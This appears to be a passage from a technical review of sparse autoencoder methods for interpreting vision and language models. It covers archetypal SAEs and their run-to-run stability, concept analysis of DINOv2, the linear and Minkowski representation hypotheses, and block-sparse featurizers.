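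Judging by the code printed in the 2025 paper, its stability comparison favours archetypal SAEs. The code takes the centroids as given, starts W as the identity matrix and starts Λ at zero, so each concept begins as one of the centroids. Two runs that share centroids therefore begin with identical dictionaries and differ only in their encoders, whereas ordinary SAEs start from random dictionaries.

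Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, tested how much this matters. They used the public notebook for archetypal SAEs, which decomposes DINOv2's activations for photographs of rabbits, and also initialized an ordinary TopK SAE from the same centroids. Their measure is a distance, so lower values are better.

| SAE | Distance between runs | R² |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 |
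| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 |

When runs shared the same initialization, the ordinary SAE was more repeatable than the archetypal SAE and reconstructed better. The archetypal runs' dictionaries were identical at the start but diverged during training.

They then gave archetypal SAEs different random starts, this time on Pythia-160m, a small language model. The distance between runs fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 during training, while for ordinary TopK SAEs it fell to 0.17. The constraint did not help independent runs agree, and in this setting it seems to have slowed their convergence toward each other.

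The measurement may also be flawed. If all activations share a large average component, concepts built from them point in similar directions whatever they represent. The average cosine similarity between DINOv2's centroids was 0.298, and subtracting the mean activation reduced it to about zero. The 2025 paper describes a standardisation step that would have fixed this, but Brzozowski and Chung, who ran this test, found no such step in the public code. It is unclear whether the published DINOv2 scores included it.

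These tests covered one image class and one layer of a language model, without a search over settings, and the random-start test did not include a vision model. Even so, the score of 0.927 is not evidence that independent runs discover the same concepts. A shared start helps if the goal is only to get the same dictionary each time, but fixing the random seed can do that too. This criticism doesn't affect the object-recovery and class-direction results, which don't depend on agreement between runs. The K-means start could still have contributed to those results, and a TopK SAE with the same start would be the natural comparison.

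Brzozowski and Chung's *Aligned Training* (2026) instead ties each concept's encoder weights to its direction in the dictionary. This made independent runs agree more closely on Gemma 2 2B, another language model.

### Running it with Overcomplete

The Kempner Institute publishes the code as Overcomplete, a PyTorch library that also includes NMF, Semi-NMF and several ordinary SAEs. After `pip install overcomplete`, training a relaxed archetypal SAE takes three steps:

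1. Collect activations from the model and run K-means on them, subtracting the mean activation first.
2. Create the SAE, for example `RATopKSAE(input_shape=768, nb_concepts=10_000, points=centroids, top_k=20, delta=1.0)`.
3. Train it with `train_sae`, as for any other SAE in the library.

The default `delta` is 1.0, the loosest setting in the ConvNeXt test, so a lower value is worth trying for a small dictionary. By default, the library also learns a scale factor that lets concepts extend beyond the weighted averages. The Kempner Institute's *Archetypal Sparse Autoencoders (TopK & Jump)* page suggests setting `use_multiplier=False` for a tighter constraint.

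To test repeatability properly, a user should rerun K-means with a new seed for each SAE, randomise the starting weights, and compare the dictionaries before and after training. If the distance between them was already near zero before training, their agreement afterwards means little.

### Which concepts come back

An average over the whole dictionary can hide large differences between concepts. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each concept was to reappear in an independently trained SAE. The stable concepts carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the unstable ones had little effect individually. A dictionary with a low average score may therefore still have a dependable core, but this doesn't guarantee that any particular concept is stable. In the 2025 paper's example, the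 second most important concept for "rabbit" in one TopK run had a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with its closest match in another run.

Training several SAEs to see which concepts are stable takes a lot of compute. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that six statistics from a single run can predict stability fairly well. Given one concept that recurs across runs and one that doesn't, a prediction based on these statistics ranks the recurring one higher about 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a prediction based only on how often each concept is active.

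Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable concepts carry some signal. In a synthetic test where they knew the right answer, separate runs recovered the same small subspace but divided it into different concept directions.

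## Reading the concepts of large models, and whether one direction per concept is enough

CRAFT usually extracts 25 concepts for a class, few enough for a user to look through them all, whereas a dictionary for a whole vision model has thousands. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) extracted 32,000 concepts from DINOv2 and studied which matter for different tasks. Some of their findings are hard to reconcile with the assumption behind SAEs that each concept is a single direction in activation space.

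### What DINOv2 uses for each task

The version of DINOv2 in the study represents an image as 261 tokens, the units that a vision transformer processes. Of these, 256 correspond to patches of the image, one "class" token summarises the whole image, and four "register" tokens have no location and give the model extra working space. Each token has an activation of 768 numbers. The researchers trained an archetypal SAE that describes each token with eight active concepts and reconstructs the activations with an R² above 88%.

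To apply DINOv2 to a task, researchers train a linear layer, called a probe, on its activations. A concept's importance for one of the probe's outputs is

average of Zᵢ × (Dᵢ · w),

where w is the list of weights that the probe uses for that output. A concept with an average code of 0.5 and a dot product of 2 scores 1. A concept with a dot product of 10 but an average code of 0.01 scores only 0.1, so the ranking favours concepts that fire often. The 2023 importance theorem applies here because the probe is linear.

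Classification uses the widest range of concepts, probably because the probe has to separate 1,000 classes. For segmentation, all of the top 50 concepts activate along the outlines of objects.

Fel and colleagues studied depth estimation by altering images in five ways, such as blurring away shadows or warping the perspective, and recording which codes changed. The important concepts fell into three main groups: perspective lines, shadows and shading, and sudden changes in fine detail. Many concepts responded to more than one of these cues. DINOv2 had not been trained on depth, but the cues are similar to those people use to judge depth with one eye.

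Hundreds of concepts activate only on the register tokens. They seem to represent properties of the whole image, including lighting, motion blur and artistic style.

### Concepts that fire away from the object

For several ImageNet classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important concepts fires almost everywhere except on the animal. Fel and colleagues call this an "Elsewhere" concept. A heatmap of such a concept covers the grass or the sofa, so a reader would naturally conclude that the classifier relies on the background.

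That conclusion would be wrong, because the concept vanishes when the animal is removed, even though the background is still there. Running RISE on the concept's code, with 8,000 passes through the model for each explanation, also showed that the animal was the region that mattered most to the code.

This can happen because attention layers pass information between tokens, so a grass patch's activation can depend on a rabbit in another part of the image. The classifier averages the patch tokens, so evidence for "rabbit" counts equally wherever it appears. A concept that fires on most patches also has a high average code, which helps explain why Elsewhere concepts rank high.

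The authors interpret these concepts as a kind of negation, meaning that the object is somewhere in the image but not in this patch. The masking test shows only that the concepts depend on the object. Every patch may instead carry some evidence for the class, while on the animal itself more specific concepts, such as ears and fur, take up the eight available places.

Anyone reading a large concept dictionary should therefore make two maps for each important concept, one showing where the concept is active and one showing which image regions change its activation when masked. CRAFT's concept heatmaps are already the second kind if the user makes them with a masking method.

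### Comparing models, and images with text

Researchers have also used SAEs to compare several models or several kinds of input. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained a shared set of concepts for DINOv2, a classifier trained on ImageNet labels, and SigLIP, which learns to match images with text. Each model had its own encoder and dictionary, but the code computed from one model had to reconstruct the activations of all three. The shared concepts ranged from colours to whole objects and tended to be the more important ones, while DINOv2 also had concepts that the others lacked. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) studied four models that represent images and text in one space. Almost every concept fired for only images or only text, yet many pointed in directions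 that barely separate the two. They attribute this to the encoder, which keeps only the highest scores and can turn a slight difference between images and text into an all-or-nothing one. They also found that dictionaries trained from different seeds had a stability of only 0.16 across all 4,096 concepts but 0.92 across the 512 most used, which accounted for about 99% of the total code.

### The linear representation hypothesis

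SAEs are based on the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, each activation is a sum of a few concept directions from a dictionary with many more directions than an activation has dimensions. The directions must also be nearly perpendicular, so that concepts interfere little with each other. In symbols, a = zD, where z has only a few non-zero entries and |Dᵢ · Dⱼ| is small for every pair of concepts.

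The DINOv2 dictionary departs from this in several ways. Three of its concepts are not sparse but fire across the entire dataset, indicating whether a patch is on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. Since every patch has a position, three such exceptions among 32,000 concepts are only weak evidence against the hypothesis.

Some concepts, such as white shirts and black shirts, point in almost opposite directions. A strict reading of the hypothesis rules this out. But this SAE's codes cannot be negative, so it needs two concepts to represent any quantity that can vary in two opposite directions. The two shirt concepts may be the ends of a single line from white to black, which is still a linear representation.

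Other concepts form clusters. More pairs of concepts point in similar directions than in a random dictionary, and training increased this overlap. Some of the clustering may come from the archetypal SAE, because in the earlier tests on DINOv2 its most similar concepts were closer to duplicates than those of a TopK SAE.

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, give another reason for caution. The two authors, who have published with Fel before, argue that overlap matters only when concepts fire together. They measure the interference between two concepts as

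Iᵢⱼ = (Dᵢ · Dⱼ) × average of ZᵢZⱼ.

Two concepts whose directions have a cosine similarity of 0.9 have zero interference if they never fire together. In SAEs trained on Pythia-160m, the overlap between directions rose during training while interference fell from its peak. A clustered dictionary can therefore still separate the concepts that occur together.

This weakens the argument from clustering, but Costa and Tolooshams did not test a large vision model. In DINOv2, similar concepts were slightly more likely to activate together (a correlation of 0.28), so the overlap is not limited to concepts that rarely activate together.

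The evidence that depends least on the SAE comes from PCA, which Fel and colleagues ran on the patch activations of single images. A few components captured most of the variation. These components changed smoothly across the image and often followed the outlines of objects, even after the researchers removed the directions that encode position. A short list of separate on-or-off concepts would not obviously produce such gradual change.

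### Sums of regions

Fel and colleagues suggest that an activation is a sum of points, one from each of several regions. The activation for a token on a rabbit might add a point near "rabbit" in a region of animals, a point near "brown" in a region of colours and a point near "fluffy" in a region of textures. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its corner points. Fel and colleagues call this the Minkowski representation hypothesis, after the Minkowski sum, which adds regions together point by point.

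They derive the idea from the way attention works. An attention head computes a weighted average of vectors called values, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Its output therefore always lies in the convex region between those values. The layer then adds up the outputs of its heads:

y = Σₕ Σᵢ αₕᵢvₕᵢ, where αₕᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ αₕᵢ = 1 for each head h.

Suppose one head mixes the values (0, 0) and (2, 0), and another mixes (0, 0) and (0, 1). Each head's possible outputs form a line segment, and adding one output from each head gives points that fill a rectangle two units wide and one unit high.

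The proof covers the output of the attention step. A transformer layer also adds the token's previous activation and applies a nonlinear network, so the final activations may not keep this shape.

The authors report three experiments on DINOv2:

- **Paths between tokens.** A straight line between two activations soon leaves the region where real activations lie, while a path through neighbouring tokens stays close to it. This is partly true by construction, since the path passes through real tokens.
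- **Reconstruction from corner points.** Weighted averages of ten corner points per image reconstructed the tokens better than an SAE did. But the corner points can adapt to each image, while the SAE uses one dictionary for all of them.
- **Grouping.** The corner points fell into groups that tended to be active together, as the hypothesis predicts.

The authors describe these results as "compatible evidence, not proof", because other geometries could produce the same patterns.

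Even if the hypothesis is right, the activations of one layer are not enough to determine which regions produced them. For example, a regular hexagon is the sum of three line segments but also of two triangles. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to decide between such alternatives.

### Blocks of directions

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, keep the idea of a sum but drop the requirement that each part be convex. They assume that each concept traces a manifold, which here means a curve or surface such as a circle, inside a small subspace. Their method, the block-sparse featurizer, divides the dictionary into blocks of b directions and reconstructs an activation as

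a ≈ Σ zᵍDᵍ, summed over the few active blocks g,

where Dᵍ contains the directions in a block and zᵍ contains their b codes.

The encoder computes codes for every block and, in two of the three versions, keeps the k blocks whose codes have the greatest length. The third version shrinks every block and drops those that reach zero. Suppose three blocks have the codes (3, 4), (4, −3) and (1, 0). Their lengths are 5, 5 and 1, so with k = 2 the encoder drops the last one. Codes can be negative, unlike those of most SAEs.

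A user first reads the length of a block's codes, which shows how strongly the concept is present, as in an ordinary SAE. The codes themselves then show which variety of the concept it is. In the block for a rabbit's face, different positions correspond to the eyes and the nose.

The first test of the method used synthetic data, made by adding up a few known shapes at a time, including circles, spheres and single directions. Each shape was matched to one block, and R² measured how much of the shape's contribution that block reconstructed. The three versions of the method scored 0.93 to 0.97, close to the maximum possible score of 0.99, while a TopK SAE scored about 0.53.

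The test favours blocks because its data were generated from the same assumption as the method, and because a single SAE direction cannot trace a circle, however well the whole dictionary works. The result does show that training can find the right blocks when they exist.

For real activations, the paper compares methods by how few bits each needs to describe them. The total includes the list of active blocks, their codes, the remaining error and a share of the bits needed to store the dictionary. Blocks save the most bits on the list. Choosing 2 of 100 blocks with three directions each takes about 12 bits, while choosing 6 of 300 separate directions takes about 40.

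On DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity tested. The best block size was two to four dimensions. Blocks with room for 16 dimensions used only about three on average.

To decide how much error to allow, the researchers degraded DINOv3's activations and measured the effect on each task. Classification and segmentation were hardly affected until R² fell to about 0.8, but depth estimation needed an R² of about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy. If DINOv2 is similar, the 32,000-concept dictionary may be missing some of what depth estimation uses.

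### Checks against known answers

InceptionV1, an older convolutional network, has well-known neurons that each respond to curves at certain orientations. SAEs had found more curve detectors, each covering a narrow range of angles. Fel and colleagues found one block that stays active at every orientation. As a curve rotates through a full circle, the block's contribution traces a closed loop.

The part of the loop that repeats once per turn accounts for 59% of the variation, the part that repeats twice for 18%, and the part that repeats three times for 12%. The twice-per-turn part could explain why some neurons respond the same way to a curve and to its 180-degree rotation. This block accounts for a family of detectors that researchers had previously described one by one.

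For DINOv3, researchers rendered twelve 3D models, including a teapot and a cow, while moving a virtual sun. They searched for blocks that changed with the lighting and found one for brightness and one for cast shadows. The strength of the brightness block followed the true brightness for every object and at every height of the sun. Because the researchers chose the blocks using these same renderings, a new set of objects would be a stricter test.

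They also changed the codes of blocks in SDXL, an image generator. Moving within a "pretzel" block produced different pictures of pretzels. They argue that such changes keep the images natural, but they give only example pictures and no measurements.

Fel and colleagues expect blocks to fit language and video poorly, and they recommend other designs where concepts are hierarchical, overlapping or spread over time.

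### The case for single-direction SAEs

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that an SAE that reconstructs activations well must preserve their geometry, even if no single concept shows it. They then examine how SAEs divide up a manifold. Ideally, a small fixed group of directions spans the whole manifold. Otherwise, different directions cover different parts of it.

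In five kinds of SAE trained on the language model Llama3.1-8B, the directions mostly covered overlapping parts of a manifold. When the concept was a calendar year, some directions responded to the last digit and others to the decade. Reconstructing a manifold took many more directions than the manifold has dimensions.

Tiling could also explain why SAEs change between runs, since the same curve can be cut up in many ways. This fits the finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that separate runs recovered the same subspace but divided it differently.

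A user can regroup the pieces after training. Bhalla and colleagues fitted a statistical model of which directions fire together and which exclude each other, after allowing for how often each one fires. It recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Comparing the directions by cosine did not work, because directions that cover parts of the same curve need not point the same way. Bhalla and colleagues call the regrouping a workaround, since directions that respond to several things blur the groups.

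In their own synthetic test, which allowed several directions to count toward one shape, TopK SAEs did best when about four concepts were active at a time. The low SAE score in the block test is therefore due partly to the method and partly to scoring one unit at a time. A tile may be enough to detect curves of one orientation, but blocks are more useful for studying how a concept varies.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, who are outside Fel's circle, ran a test in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026). They trained three kinds of SAE on DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer, using three image collections. To score a concept, they had one model caption small regions of images. A language model then guessed what the concept was from these captions and the concept's activity, and used that guess to predict the concept's activity on other images. The score is the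 correlation between predicted and real activity.

Reconstruction was good, with an R² of 0.89 to 0.99, but average interpretability scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. Only three pairs among the seven measures correlated more strongly than 0.6, and none included the new score. A dictionary that reconstructs well or has nearly perpendicular directions may therefore still be hard to understand.

The study also found more overlap between concepts in the sparser SAEs, the opposite of what one would expect from the linear representation hypothesis. But the three SAEs differed in design as well as sparsity, with about 50%, 20% and 0.8% of their concepts active, so the design may explain the overlap rather than the sparsity. All three were far denser than the DINOv2 dictionary, which uses 8 concepts out of 32,000. The sparsest design, which picks concepts one after another, also had the highest average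 score, about 0.35, compared with 0.26 and 0.08 for the others. Low scores for some SAEs therefore don't show that single directions are inadequate in general.

A low score can also come from the captions, which lose visual detail. Chiaburu and colleagues compared their method with 16 people on two concepts, "branches" and "water". Across 14 images, the language model's scores correlated with the participants' scores at 0.62, but with so few images the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. They did not test block-sparse featurizers, so whether people find a block easier to understand than a direction is still an open question.
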